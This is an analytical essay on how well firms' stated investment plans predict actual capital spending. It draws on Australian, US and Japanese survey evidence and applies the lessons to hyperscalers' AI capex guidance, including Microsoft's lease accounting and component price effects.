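Correcting the plans removes the average error but not the variation around it. In an example from Cassidy and colleagues, if the best forecast at the start of a financial year is no growth in spending on mining buildings, the outcome will be between a 15% fall and a 15% rise only half the time. The errors were still surprisingly large at the sixth estimate, when firms had already reported nine months of actual spending.

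The errors Burnell reports for last year's ratio also differ by industry. For the first estimate, the root mean square error was 12.8% in manufacturing, 21.3% in mining and 26.6% in finance and property. By the sixth estimate, all three were below 5%.

The RBA published a range around its forecasts in November 2013. Its economists corrected the plans with the long-run average, calculated the root mean square error of past forecasts made the same way, and drew a band one such error above and below the forecast. They measured errors in logarithms, so an error of 0.10 around a forecast of 100 gives a band from about 90 to 111.

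Berkelmans and Spence found that past errors fell inside such a band about 60–70% of the time for equipment and 70–80% for buildings. The share is higher for buildings because a few very large misses widen the band for every other year, not because the forecasts are better. The worst miss was for mining buildings in 2005-06, when the corrected first estimate was less than half of actual spending. The band also relies on overestimates and underestimates being equally likely, which is doubtful in a boom.

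Corrected plans beat some naive benchmarks but not others, and the result also depends on the type of asset and how early the estimate is. Cassidy and colleagues found that early estimates of equipment spending, which they called "impressionistic at best", were little or no better than assuming long-run average growth. They also used corrected plans to forecast investment in the national accounts, and compared these forecasts with ones based on last year's growth and on average growth over five years. The corrected plans were much more accurate than both benchmarks for buildings, and more accurate for equipment from the second estimate on.

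In Berkelmans and Spence's test, the early non-mining estimates failed to beat a harder benchmark, average growth since 1960. They even made the test easier for the plans by assuming that forecasters already knew the previous year's total when firms gave their first and second estimates.

### Correcting the plans for 2025-26 and 2026-27

In August 2025, a forecaster had the third estimate for 2025-26, A$174.8 billion, and the outcome for 2024-25, A$188.8 billion. The estimate alone implied a fall of 7%. The 2024-25 outcome was 1.11 times that year's third estimate of A$170.7 billion, and the median ratio was 1.08. As a naive benchmark, the forecaster could repeat the previous year's growth of 3.8% (ABS, *New capital expenditure rises 0.2 per cent*, 2025).

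| Method | Forecast (A$ billion) | Shortfall against the outcome of 210.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without correction | 174.8 | 35.2 |
| Plan × median ratio | 188.8 | 21.2 |
| Plan × last year's ratio | 193.3 | 16.7 |
| Last year's growth repeated | 196.0 | 14.0 |

Correcting the plan removed 40–50% of the error, but the benchmark that ignored the plan was closer. One year isn't enough to rank the methods, but this result is a reason not to assume that a corrected plan gives the best forecast. Three months later, multiplying the fourth estimate of A$191.3 billion by the median ratio of 1.03 would have given A$197.0 billion. CommBank's *Data centre boom and new planes drive biggest business investment jump* (2025) reported that companies planned to invest A$202.8 billion, which is 1.06 times the ABS's figure. The bank had apparently corrected the figure already, so readers who applied a ratio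 to its number would have corrected the plan twice.

The fourth estimate for 2026-27 is A$223.7 billion, according to the ABS's *Private New Capital Expenditure and Expected Expenditure, Australia, September 2026* (2026). Uncorrected, it implies growth of 6.5%. Multiplying it by the median ratio of actual to estimated spending, 1.03, gives A$230.4 billion, or 9.7% growth. Last year's ratio of 1.10 gives A$245.6 billion, or 16.9%. The lowest and highest fourth-estimate ratios between 1987-88 and 2019-20 were 0.94 and 1.14, which would give a range from A$210 billion, or no growth, to A$255 billion.

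Plans have also strengthened as the year has gone on. Each estimate for 2026-27 has been further above the same estimate a year earlier: the first was 7% higher, the second 11%, the third 15% and the fourth 17%. Forecasters need to check which comparison a news report uses. CME Group described the second estimate as 9.9% higher than the one a year earlier, but the ABS's *Data centre investment drives new capital expenditure* shows that 9.9% was the rise since the first estimate, three months before.

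The ABS attributes much of this to data centers. In August 2026, it attributed the higher plans for 2026-27 to data centers and renewable energy projects in *New capital expenditure down 3.6 per cent in June*. In November, it reported that actual spending had risen 12.2% in the September quarter, the largest rise since the mining boom in 2011. Robert Ewing, its head of business statistics, said in *Data centre investment continues to drive new capital expenditure* (2026) that spending over the past year was "driven by businesses investing significantly in equipment for data centres".

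The figures support him. After adjusting for inflation and seasonal effects, equipment accounted for about A$6.0 billion of the quarter's A$6.5 billion rise. Spending in information media and telecommunications rose 86.7%, but that industry includes phone networks, so it is only a rough measure of data center spending.

The shift towards equipment is a reason to expect a ratio above the median of 1.03. Equipment made up 54% of spending in the September quarter, up from 47% a year earlier, and firms outside mining usually spend more on it than they plan. Their median ratio for equipment at the fourth estimate is 1.15, and in 2023-24 the ratio was 1.24. In *The state of Australian business investment in 2026*, CEDA, an Australian economic research group, also expected firms to raise their 2026-27 plans during the year.

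But server purchases are uneven. Equipment spending rose 18.1% in the March quarter, fell 8.9% in the June quarter and rose 23.1% in the September quarter. The fourth estimate already includes the September jump. If some firms simply received their servers early, they will spend less in the following quarters, and the ratio of actual to planned spending will end up closer to 1. I therefore expect spending of between A$230 billion and A$246 billion, with a real chance that it falls above or below that range.

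## Why firms spend more or less than they planned, in ordinary years and in booms

A past realization ratio can correct a stated plan only while the causes of the past misses persist, and those causes can't be identified from the ratio alone. A firm may spend 20% more than it planned because customers ordered more than it expected, because machine prices rose, or because it left small purchases out of the plan. Firms leave out small purchases every year, but a surge in orders can end within months.

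### Surprises since the plan

Economists use a realization function to relate the gap between planned and actual spending to its causes. In *The Relationship Between Actual Investment and Survey-Based Expectations*, the Reserve Bank of Australia study from 1988, Paul Brennan and Tania Milavec start from the fact that spending is a price times a quantity:

actual spending / planned spending = (actual price / expected price) × (actual quantity / planned quantity)

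Suppose a company plans to buy 100 machines at $1 million each and ends up buying 105 at $1.04 million each. Its realization ratio is 1.04 × 1.05 = 1.09, and almost half of the overshoot comes from higher prices. This matters for AI forecasts because a company that pays more for the same servers exceeds its capex plan without adding any extra computing capacity.

Brennan and Milavec then assume that firms revise their plans when they learn something new about demand, profits, wages, prices or interest rates. In logarithms, the function is:

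log(actual / planned) = a + b × surprise in demand + c × surprise in interest rates + ...

Each surprise is the logarithm of the ratio of the actual value to the value firms expected. The official survey covered only firms' investment expectations, so the two economists had to construct the others. For demand, profits and wages, they averaged the current year and the two before it. For interest rates, they used the future rate implied by the prices of short-term bank bills. A surprise in demand therefore mostly measures how far demand departed from its recent level.

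They fitted the function to plans that Australian firms gave in July and August, at the start of the financial year, for the 13 years from 1974-75 to 1986-87. For each type of asset, they ended up with two variables:

| Effect on the realization ratio | Construction | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Demand 1% above expectations | +4.1% | left out |
| Profits 1% above expectations | left out | +1.3% |
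| Short-term interest rate 1% above expectations | −0.45% | −0.31% |
| Share of variation explained | 78% | 82% |
| Root mean square error | 4.9% | 2.3% |

An interest rate 1% above expectations here means 10.1% when firms expected 10%. If the rate were 11%, the construction ratio would be about 4% lower. The paper's text describes the coefficient as the effect of a full percentage point, which would make the effect only about a tenth as large. But the variable is a ratio of two rates, so the larger effect seems right. Interest rates may matter more for AI spending as more of it relies on borrowing.

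Brennan and Milavec suggest why spending on buildings and spending on equipment respond to different surprises. Investors in buildings hope for capital gains, which are more likely when the economy is busy. Equipment loses value, so lenders are warier of financing it and firms depend more on their own profits to pay for it.

The close fit is less impressive than it looks because the economists had only 13 observations, tried more variables than they kept, and measured the fit on the same years they used for the estimates. For plans made in April and May, the construction equation explained only 36% of the variation. For plans made in January and February, the interest rate effect reversed, and higher rates appeared to raise spending relative to plan.

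The function also needs the actual values of demand, profits and interest rates, which nobody knows when firms make their plans. It can explain a miss afterwards, but a forecaster using it in advance has to predict how those values will differ from what firms expected. One test does help with the choice of a ratio, because adding the previous year's ratio to the equations didn't improve them. At least in these data, last year's ratio was useful only to the extent that last year's conditions continued.

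*Short-Run Capital Expenditure Anticipations and Realizations* (Eisner, 1978) uses about 4,700 investment plans that US firms gave, generally in March, for 1955 to 1968. The firms also said how much they expected their sales to change, so Eisner could measure sales surprises directly. He found that recent profits, changes in sales, and the difference between actual and expected sales accounted for part of the gap between planned and actual spending.

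The gap between planned and actual spending also followed the business cycle. Eisner's averages imply that firms spent about 9% more than planned in 1955, a boom year, and about 11% less in 1960, a recession year. Over the whole period, spending was about 3–5% below plan.

Firms rarely foresaw a downturn in Eisner's yearly averages. Average spending, adjusted for inflation, fell in five of the fourteen years, but firms had planned a fall in only one of them, 1958, after spending had already dropped in 1957. In all nine years when spending rose, they had planned a rise. Some of the missed falls were small, and the inflation adjustment may explain part of the problem. Eisner assumed that firms planned at the prices of the time, so if they had already allowed for higher prices, their plans would look too high.

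### The cost of departing from a plan

In *Capital Budgeting, Uncertainty, and Misallocation*, Charoenwong, Kimura and colleagues (2021) tested whether firms' investment plans contain information beyond their expectations about sales and profits. If the plans don't, a forecaster who knows those expectations doesn't need them. The study used Japanese government surveys of about 6,000 firms a year from fiscal 2005 to 2016. About six weeks into each fiscal year, firms reported their expected sales and profits and their planned investment for the full year.

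The researchers compared firms in the same industry and year. Their main measure of expected performance was productivity, roughly the revenue a firm expects to earn from a given amount of capital and labor. Expected productivity and a few basic facts about the firm explained 8% of the variation in investment. Adding the firm's investment plan raised this to 47% and cut the estimated effect of expected productivity by more than three-quarters. Using expected sales instead of productivity gave similar results.

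Firms invested more than planned when their productivity turned out better than expected, and less when it turned out worse. But plans still predicted spending after the researchers accounted for these surprises, so firms evidently adjusted their spending only partly.

Firms may stay close to their plans partly because departing from them is expensive. In the Japanese data, a deviation of one percentage point in either direction was associated with a profit margin 0.3 points lower the following year, compared with an average margin of 6.7% of sales. For a firm with average sales of $670 million, that is about $2 million. The comparison controls for the firm's actual investment and productivity, but the link could still arise because badly run firms both abandon their plans and earn less.

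These results suggest that a company's capex figure is a better guide for AI forecasters than its executives' remarks about strong demand. They also suggest that the largest companies may plan fairly carefully. Charoenwong and colleagues found that more productive firms made smaller errors in forecasting their own productivity, and in their model firms spend over five times as much on better information as on changing plans later. Still, the data cover ordinary Japanese firms in a period without an investment boom, and over half of the variation in their investment was unexplained.

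### Plans based on recent profits

If expected profits influence investment plans, errors in those expectations will affect the plans too. Duke University surveys chief financial officers of US companies each quarter about the percentage change they expect in their companies' earnings and capital spending over the next 12 months. *Expectations and Investment* (Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer, 2016) compared the answers from 1998 to 2012 with the actual changes.

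When finance chiefs as a group expected earnings to grow one percentage point faster, they planned about 0.6 points more growth in capital spending. Actual business investment over the next 12 months also grew about 0.6 points faster. The correlation between planned and actual growth was 0.78, similar to the correlation for Germany's spring survey.

Financial markets already reflected part of this information. Controlling for recent stock returns, or for changes in the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, reduced the estimated effect of earnings expectations on actual investment to less than 0.3 points, though the effect remained statistically reliable. Expected earnings are a much better guide to investment across the economy than to one company's capex, and they explained only about 4% of the variation in spending growth among individual firms.

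The finance chiefs were too optimistic about earnings growth after good years and too pessimistic after bad ones. When corporate earnings rose by one percentage point of assets, for example from 6% to 7%, earnings growth slowed by about 12 percentage points on average over the next year, but finance chiefs expected it to slow by only 3. They seem to have expected unusually good or bad results to last longer than they did.

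If planned investment growth rises 0.6 points for each point of expected earnings growth, firms that overestimate earnings growth by nine points would plan investment growth about five points too high. This is a rough calculation. Gennaioli and colleagues don't estimate how much the errors distort investment, because nobody can observe what firms would have spent with accurate expectations.

Public relations doesn't easily explain the errors either. The survey's organizers never publish individual replies, so finance chiefs had no obvious reason to exaggerate. The researchers also considered whether respondents had misunderstood the question or reported something other than an average, and found little support for either explanation. But the finance chiefs' data cover only about 14 years, in which two severe downturns followed periods of high profits.

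Checking companies' plans against analysts' forecasts won't solve the problem. Analysts' earnings expectations had a correlation of 0.65 with those of finance chiefs, and analysts made the same kind of error in data going back to 1985. A consensus forecast that agrees with a company's guidance may therefore be just as optimistic. Hyperscalers' guidance follows several years of rising spending, so both companies and analysts may be too optimistic when AI demand slows.

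### Small purchases, short horizons and construction delays

Firms can miss their plans without any surprise in the economy. Small firms often enter zero for future purchases, so their actual spending exceeds their plans, particularly for equipment. Larger firms know they will need to buy things they haven't yet identified, but they may not budget for them a year in advance.

A longer horizon also leaves more time for conditions to change. Economists at the RBA found in 2012 that Australian realization ratios rose and fell with business conditions more strongly for early estimates than for late ones. But even firms' expectations for the next quarter had large errors, although forecasts based on them did at least as well as other methods.

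Construction delays can push a firm's spending below its plan for the year. When work on a building runs late, some of the spending moves into the following year, even if the firm still intends to finish at the planned cost. The RBA economists think unexpected delays explain why Australian firms usually spend less on buildings and mining projects than their later estimates. A forecaster who overestimates spending in the first year and mistakes the delay for a cancellation will then underestimate spending in the next.

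Cost overruns raise spending relative to plan, because firms often finish a project they have committed to even if it becomes more expensive. Brennan and Milavec thought this might be one reason why Australian firms spent more than planned on average. A large project can run both late and over budget. The delay lowers spending in a given year while the overrun raises it, so a ratio of actual to planned spending near 1 doesn't prove that the project is going to plan.

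For hyperscalers, the likeliest biases of this kind are construction delays and changes in server prices after they give their guidance.

### The Australian mining boom

Australian mining companies' spending plans were wrong in several different ways within about seven years. They normally spent less than they had estimated for the year, but in the mid-2000s they spent much more because commodity prices rose faster than they expected.

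The financial crisis then reversed the direction of the errors. Commodity prices fell, and mining companies lowered their spending plans for 2008-09 and 2009-10. They cut planned equipment spending more than planned construction, which has longer lead times. Mining investment fell by 7% in 2009-10. The companies made these cuts in response to falling prices, so their earlier plans did not predict them.

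Firms' estimates were much better at predicting the recovery. Using firms' first estimates for 2010-11, made in early 2010, and correcting for the usual bias, the RBA economists would have forecast a rise of 50–110% in spending on mining buildings and structures, depending on the method. Over the next 18 months, companies gradually lowered their estimates, and spending rose by about 40%. All the methods would have correctly predicted a boom, but even the most cautious would have overestimated the first year's growth.

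The first estimates for 2011-12 implied a rise of 70–105%. The mid-2012 survey showed a rise of about 85%, which was within that range, though companies had again lowered their estimates a little. In both years, actual spending was unusually low relative to plans. Mining investment as a whole still grew by more than 130% in the two years to June 2012.

The RBA economists suggest that the shortfalls came from delays in large, complicated projects, particularly liquefied natural gas plants. Companies had parts of some plants built overseas and shipped to Australia. The capital spending survey recorded spending on these parts as ownership passed to the mining company, usually as the company made payments during construction. If work fell behind, the payments probably came later too.

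Firms had good reason to expect growth from the project pipeline, but they couldn't tell from it how fast they could build. Even in mid-2012, after firms had given three estimates for 2012-13, the corrected figures implied a rise in mining investment of anywhere from 30% to 50%.

As with the gas projects, companies announce data centers long before they finish them, many companies build at once, and a missing component can delay an entire site. The mining record therefore suggests taking announced growth seriously while expecting some of it to come later. The size of the shortfall differed between two consecutive years of the same boom, so the record doesn't support subtracting a fixed percentage from companies' plans.

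### American technology spending in 2000 and 2001

US companies were still planning to increase technology spending after the technology boom had ended. Capital spending on equipment and software began a marked decline in mid-2000, according to McCarthy's *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York article. *CIOs to Spend Less on IT in 2001* (Bekker, 2000) reported a year-end survey by the investment bank Morgan Stanley Dean Witter of 150 chief information officers, the executives in charge of companies' technology. They expected their budgets to grow by 8% in 2001, after growing by 12% in 2000. Only 16% expected a cut.

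In January 2001, another survey, by the research firm Gartner and the investment firm SoundView, also found planned growth of 8%. By autumn, respondents expected only 2.5%, and 59% had spent less than budgeted through September, according to ClickZ's *IT Budgets Rose Slightly in 2001*. The results below also include official figures from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Annual Capital Expenditures* and an estimate from the San Francisco Fed's *IT Investment* (2005).

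| Growth | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology budgets, planned around the start of 2001 | +12% | +8% |
| Technology budgets, expected in autumn 2001 | – | +2.5% |
| Total US business capital spending | +10.9% | −4.4% |
| US business spending on equipment | – | −6.1% |
| Capital spending by the information sector | +30.4% | −8.7% |
| Investment in information technology, after inflation | +24% a year in 1995–2000 | nearly −11% |

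The first two rows aren't directly comparable with the rest, because technology budgets include running costs and the other rows cover only investment. Gartner estimated that maintenance and other continuing costs typically took 75% of technology spending. If the whole shortfall, from 8% planned growth to 2.5%, came out of the remaining quarter, spending on new projects was about a fifth below plan. This helps explain how budgets could still grow while investment fell.

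Estimates of total technology spending also varied. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Soon Will the IT Spending Slump End* (2002) reports that an industry group put US growth at less than 1% in 2001, while the consulting firm Giga Information Group expected a drop of as much as 5%. By any of these measures, technology executives had expected growth to slow but had not expected the slump that occurred.

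Technology spending began to slow before the September 11 attacks, so the attacks alone don't explain the cuts. In Forrester's *The Weakening Economy, Not Terrorism, Causes Tumbling IT Budgets*, a survey of more than 800 large companies, more than half of the respondents blamed the weak economy for cuts in technology spending. The number of large North American companies that had cut their online-business budgets nearly doubled in five months.

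Telecommunications companies were at the center of the boom, but the surveys of chief information officers are a poor guide to their spending because the surveys mostly reflect companies that use technology. McCarthy thinks overly optimistic profit expectations in the communications industries probably caused an unsustainable investment surge in 2000. This matches the pattern in the Duke survey, though his evidence is about whole industries rather than individual finance chiefs' forecasts.

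Spending also fell unevenly within the information sector. Wired phone carriers still spent $73.8 billion in 2001, half of the sector's total. Spending fell by 45% to $7.5 billion at a group of telecom resellers, satellite companies and smaller carriers, and by 61% to $3.5 billion at information services companies. A forecast of the sector's total based only on its largest spenders could have missed much of the fall.

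Executives and analysts then misjudged the recovery. In autumn 2001, Gartner's respondents expected technology budgets to grow by 1.5% in 2002, and SoundView's chief executive said the bottom had been reached. Some analysts predicted a rebound, but Knowledge at Wharton described 2002 as a disappointment for most technology firms.

### How lead time and asset life affect the errors

Long construction times make some plans more reliable, because firms have to commit money early. In Eisner's data, plans accounted for 91% of the variation over time in individual utilities' spending, compared with 45% for stores. Eisner attributed the utilities' result to better-formulated plans and firmer commitments. US utilities increased their capital spending by 35% in 2001, when total business investment fell. Demand for electricity may have contributed as much to that increase as long construction times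 did.

Firms can usually cut spending on equipment faster than spending on buildings. In 2001, US spending on structures was about the same as in 2000, while equipment spending fell 6.1%. Mining companies made a similar choice during the financial crisis.

The evidence on upward surprises is less consistent. The RBA's 2012 study found that the realization ratio for equipment followed business conditions more closely than the ratio for buildings, but Brennan and Milavec, using older data, estimated that construction responded very strongly to unexpected demand. The types of building may explain the difference, since an office developer can start or stop a small project more easily than a gas company can change a plant that takes years to build.

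AI capex includes both kinds of asset, servers and the data centers that house them. Data centers and their power supplies take years to plan and build, so a company that suddenly wants more computing capacity can't always use additional servers immediately. If demand weakens and its contracts allow, it can stop ordering servers sooner than it can abandon a half-finished building. Even the largest companies revise their plans, as Meta did when it lowered its planned capex for 2023.

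How long servers last affects how much spending a company can postpone. Suppose a company's server purchases have grown by 35% a year, roughly the average growth in the five hyperscalers' capex since 2022, and each server lasts six years. Because 1.35 to the sixth power is about 6, the servers now due for replacement cost about one-sixth as much as the company's current purchases. The company could cut the other five-sixths, which goes toward expansion, without losing existing capacity. If purchases had been flat for six years, all of the current ones would be replacements.

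In 2001, most of companies' technology budgets went to running and maintaining existing systems, so total budgets kept growing even as companies cut new projects. Hyperscaler capex excludes most running costs and, in a boom, includes little replacement spending, so a similar pullback from new AI projects would cut it by a much larger percentage.

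## What a reported capex figure includes

In April 2026, Microsoft expected its capex for the calendar year to be about $190 billion. By late October it expected about $170 billion. About three-quarters of the drop came from a change in how long Microsoft assumes its buildings will last, rather than from a cutback in investment. Spending can differ from plan because of surprises in demand, prices and construction, but also because the planned and reported figures include different things.

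### Leases inside and outside capex

A company that needs a data center can build one or rent one from a developer. Accountants classify long leases as finance leases or operating leases. With a finance lease, the tenant in effect buys the building with borrowed money, so it records the building as its own property and the future rent as debt. An operating lease is closer to ordinary rent, which the tenant records as a running cost each year.

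Under US accounting rules, a lease is a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's remaining life, and companies commonly set the threshold at 75%. If a company signs a 15-year lease on a new data center and expects the building to last 15 years, the lease is a finance lease. If it expects the building to last 25 years, the same lease covers only 60% of the building's life and is usually an operating lease. Other tests can still make it a finance lease, for example if the rent is worth nearly the full price of the building.

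Microsoft (2026) includes finance leases in its capex but not operating leases. The other large spenders have used different definitions in recent years. The table shows how a $10 billion finance lease would affect each company's headline figure, assuming a 15-year term and 4.5% interest, the average rate on Microsoft's finance leases.

| Company | What headline capex counts | Added in the first year |
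|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Assets received, plus the full value of finance leases when they begin | $10 billion |
| Meta | Cash paid for property and equipment, plus repayments of principal on finance leases | about $0.5 billion |
| Alphabet | Cash paid for property and equipment | nothing |
| Amazon | Cash paid for property and equipment, minus proceeds from sales and incentives | nothing |

Totals for the whole group, such as the estimate of up to $828 billion for 2026, therefore add up figures that measure different things. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft's capex included $24.6 billion of new finance leases, about a sixth of the total, but left out $4.6 billion of new operating leases.

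### Microsoft's figure for calendar 2026

On Microsoft's April 29 earnings call, chief financial officer Amy Hood said the company expected to invest roughly $190 billion in calendar 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

On July 29, she announced that Microsoft would extend the assumed life of its data centers and offices from 15 to 25 years, starting that month. More of its future data-center leases would then be operating leases, which lowered the calendar 2026 figure to about $175 billion. Microsoft will still pay rent on these buildings, but the payments will count as running costs, according to btw.media (2026). Microsoft said its investment expectations for the year otherwise "remain unchanged". Dan Romanoff, an analyst at Morningstar, told clients he did not view the accounting change as controversial, according to CFO Dive (2026).

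The new assumption removed about $15 billion, even though it applied to only half of calendar 2026. All the finance leases that Microsoft began in the first half of the year came to $10.3 billion, so the company must have expected a large batch of data-center leases to begin in the second half.

The last revision reflects a real delay in spending. In the *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), from October 28, Hood put calendar 2026 capex at about $170 billion because outside companies were late delivering computing capacity. Microsoft had expected capex of over $50 billion in the September quarter but reported $45.2 billion. Hood expected the late capacity to arrive in the first half of 2027, so most of this spending has moved into the next calendar year.

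A supplier's delay can lower Microsoft's capex because some of Microsoft's contracts for computing services are leases of particular machines. Hood referred to "GPU lease deliveries" from outside suppliers; GPUs are the processors that run most AI work. Payments for computing services are normally an operating expense, but when such a contract is a finance lease, its full value enters capex on the day the lease begins. One late delivery can therefore move billions of dollars from one quarter to another.

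The suppliers may not be responsible for all of the delay. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) cites a CNBC report that Microsoft had asked for a networking upgrade at IREN, one of these suppliers, and that this moved the start of some capacity to January or February. IREN blamed supplier scheduling and a design revision by an unnamed customer. Bloomberg and CNBC also reported that Microsoft was reviewing its relationships with such suppliers, so some of the delayed capacity might never arrive.

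### Fiscal years and cash payments

Microsoft's fiscal 2026 ran from July 2025 through June 2026. Thurrott's *Microsoft Earnings Analysis* (2026) puts capex for that fiscal year at $145.3 billion. Calendar 2026 covers the second half of fiscal 2026 and the first half of fiscal 2027.

Some press reports described the $175 billion as a forecast for fiscal 2027, but Hood said it was for calendar year 2026. Microsoft had already spent $72.9 billion of that by the end of June, so only the remaining $102 billion was a forecast in July.

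Mistaking the calendar 2026 forecast for a fiscal 2027 forecast would also make a small shortfall look like a large overshoot. If Microsoft spends $170 billion in calendar 2026, about $97 billion of it will have been spent in the second half. Spending the same amount in the first half of 2027 would bring the fiscal 2027 total to $194 billion, 11% above the misread forecast, and Hood expects spending to accelerate.

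Cash payments give yet another total. Microsoft counts equipment in capex when it arrives, but it may pay the supplier in a different quarter. It also pays for finance leases over many years. Hood gave these figures on the three calls, in billions of dollars:

| Quarter of 2026 | Capex | Finance leases within capex | Cash paid for property and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 31.9 | 4.7 | 30.9 |
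| April–June | 41.0 | 5.6 | 35.8 |
| July–September | 45.2 | 7.4 | 39.4 |
| Total | 118.1 | 17.7 | 106.1 |

Over the nine months, cash payments were $12 billion lower than capex, but they may catch up later. Microsoft's annual report shows that it still owed $26.7 billion for property and equipment at the end of June, compared with $6.9 billion a year earlier. Paying these bills will add to its cash spending even without new deliveries.

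Outsiders can't use the published figures to convert capex exactly into cash paid. In fiscal 2026, Microsoft's capex minus new finance leases was only about $5 billion higher than the $115.9 billion it paid in cash, even though its unpaid bills rose by about $20 billion.

Microsoft also spends money on hardware before that spending counts as capex. At the end of June, other companies owed it $27.8 billion related to purchases of server components, up from $8.2 billion a year earlier. Microsoft seems to be financing parts for the companies that build its servers. If so, the cost will appear in capex only when the finished servers arrive.

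### One year, several realization ratios

The ratio of actual to planned spending for 2026 depends on which of these measures a tester uses. Suppose Microsoft reports capex of exactly $170 billion for the year.

| Actual spending | Stated plan | R |
|---|---|---|
| Reported capex, $170 billion | April, $190 billion | 0.89 |
| Reported capex, $170 billion | July, $175 billion | 0.97 |
| Capex with the reclassified leases added back, $185 billion | April, $190 billion | 0.97 |
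| Cash paid, about $154 billion | April, $190 billion | 0.81 |
| Fiscal 2026 capex, $145.3 billion | April, $190 billion | 0.76 |

The cash figure is based on an assumed gap of about $4 billion between capex and cash in the December quarter, the average gap for the previous three quarters.

Only the second and third rows compare the plan with spending on the same basis. In both, Microsoft is on course to spend about 3% less than planned, because of late deliveries. The 11% shortfall in the first row comes mostly from the lease change, and the last two rows compare the plan with a different measure or a different year. All the figures are rounded, so the 3% is approximate.

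The lease change will also distort Microsoft's capex growth rate for 2027. Capex for the first half of 2026 includes data-center leases classified under the old assumption, while capex for 2027 will exclude similar leases all year. Other things being equal, Microsoft's capex would grow more slowly than its computing capacity. A forecaster who fits a trend through both years needs to add the missing leases back, but Microsoft may not publish enough detail to do so precisely.

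At the end of June, Microsoft had $329.1 billion of signed leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centers, with start dates up to fiscal 2033. Some still depend on conditions in the contracts. Many could begin without ever being counted in capex, so a forecaster who looks only at capex could miss a large part of the company's expansion.

### How much of capex is for AI

Even a consistent capex figure includes spending that has little to do with AI. Amazon spent $27.6 billion of its third-quarter capex outside its cloud business. A 10% increase in that spending would have raised total capex by $2.8 billion without adding any cloud servers. The cloud share is also only an upper limit on AI capex, since the cloud business runs ordinary websites and databases too.

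Microsoft reports the type of asset it buys but not its purpose. Roughly two-thirds of its capex in the June quarter, and three-quarters in the September quarter, went to short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and general-purpose processors. Hood said customers were building products that used both. AI spending is getting harder to separate from other computing spending, because AI agents also run ordinary software, which needs general-purpose processors.

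Some of the new servers replace old ones. Epoch AI therefore tracks the original cost of all the property and equipment Microsoft holds, which falls when the company retires a server. This total rose by $133 billion in fiscal 2026, compared with capex of $145.3 billion. Servers, network equipment and software accounted for $83 billion of the rise, and buildings and their improvements for $45 billion. Epoch AI considers the rise a better guide to AI expansion than capex, though it still includes servers that do no AI work.

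### Higher prices for the same machines

Higher prices alone can add a lot to a spending plan. Microsoft expected to spend $190 billion in 2026, and Hood attributed "approximately $25 billion" of that, or 13%, to "the impact of higher component pricing". Without the price increases, the same purchases would have cost about $165 billion.

If Microsoft had planned to spend $165 billion at the old prices and then spent $190 billion on the same equipment, R would be 1.15. A reader could not tell from the total alone whether prices or the quantity of equipment had risen 15%.

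The price increase is larger for computing hardware than for capex as a whole. Hood said that a price effect of this size mostly concerned short-lived assets. If these made up two-thirds of the $190 billion, Microsoft planned to spend about $127 billion on them, including $25 billion due to higher prices. The same hardware would have cost $102 billion before, so its price rose by roughly a quarter. This is a rough estimate, because Hood did not say which earlier prices she was comparing with.

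Higher prices also explain much of the short-term growth. Hood expected capex to rise from $31.9 billion in the March quarter to over $40 billion in the June quarter, with about $5 billion of the increase coming from higher component prices. Capex rose by $9.1 billion, so if her estimate was right, higher prices accounted for more than half of the increase.

Other companies face the same problem. TechInsights reported in *Hyperscaler Earnings Takeaways Q1 2026* (2026) that supply constraints, particularly in memory chips, were forcing cloud companies to raise their spending plans. The report gave no breakdown by company. Microsoft's estimate shouldn't be applied to every company, because one that bought its memory early or designs its own chips may have paid less.

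Upward revisions to capex plans in 2026 are therefore weaker evidence of growing AI capacity than they appear. They may even reflect a shortage of the components companies need to expand. Forecasters who want to know how many chips planned spending will buy have to estimate prices separately.

### Counting the same machines more than once

Microsoft, its suppliers and its customers can all report spending on, or revenue from, the same machines. Suppose a data center company builds a $10 billion site, including $6 billion of chips. The chipmaker reports $6 billion of revenue, and the data center company reports $10 billion of capex. Microsoft then rents the whole site under a finance lease and adds $10 billion to its own capex. Finally, an AI company signs a contract to pay Microsoft $14 billion for computing services over several years.

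Adding these figures gives $40 billion, but the only investment is one $10 billion data center. Adding only the capex figures would still count the site twice, once for the owner and once for Microsoft. With an operating lease, only the owner would report capex.

*Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reported that the AI company Anthropic had committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing services between November 2026 and May 2033, or about $6.8 billion a year, however much it uses. The payments will help cover the cost of Microsoft's servers and data centers, along with electricity, staff and profit, so adding them to Microsoft's capex would count much of the same hardware twice.

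Microsoft also recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in fiscal 2026. This includes payments under a revenue-sharing agreement, so it is not an exact measure of OpenAI's spending on computing.

The reports also record the same chips at different times. A chipmaker records revenue when it delivers the chips, the data center's owner may pay before or after that, and the AI company pays for years afterwards. Because of delays, the same machines can appear in the chipmaker's 2026 revenue and Microsoft's 2027 capex. Comparing the two totals for a single year could then wrongly suggest that someone had bought chips without using them.

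The safest approach is to measure spending at one point in this chain. To estimate the world's total computing capacity, a forecaster can use the capex of the companies that own the machines, leaving out equipment they rent from one another. To estimate what OpenAI or Anthropic can afford to train, a forecaster needs that company's own spending on compute, most of which other companies record as revenue.

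## The record of the largest AI spenders' guidance

Meta has the longest usable record among the large AI spenders. It publishes an annual capex range in its results releases and counts principal payments on finance leases in both the range and the spending it later reports, so a forecaster can compare the two directly. Alphabet gives its range on earnings calls, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, usually gives a single round number. Microsoft has no comparable record before 2026, because its filings contain no annual capex guidance.

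### Completed years

The table compares guidance with results, in billions of dollars. R is the result divided by the midpoint of the guidance.

| Company and year | Guidance | When the company gave it | Actual | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta 2022 | 30–34 | mid-2022 | 32.0 | 1.00 |
| Meta 2023 | 34–39 | October 2022 | 28.1 | 0.77 |
| Meta 2024 | 30–35 | October 2023 | 39.2 | 1.21 |
| Meta 2025 | 60–65 | January 2025 | 72.2 | 1.16 |
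| Alphabet 2025 | about 75 | February 2025 | 91.4 | 1.22 |

Meta gave its 2022 range halfway through the year, so that range isn't a fair test (Meta, 2022). The other four figures are first guidance, and actual spending was 16–23% above or below the midpoint.

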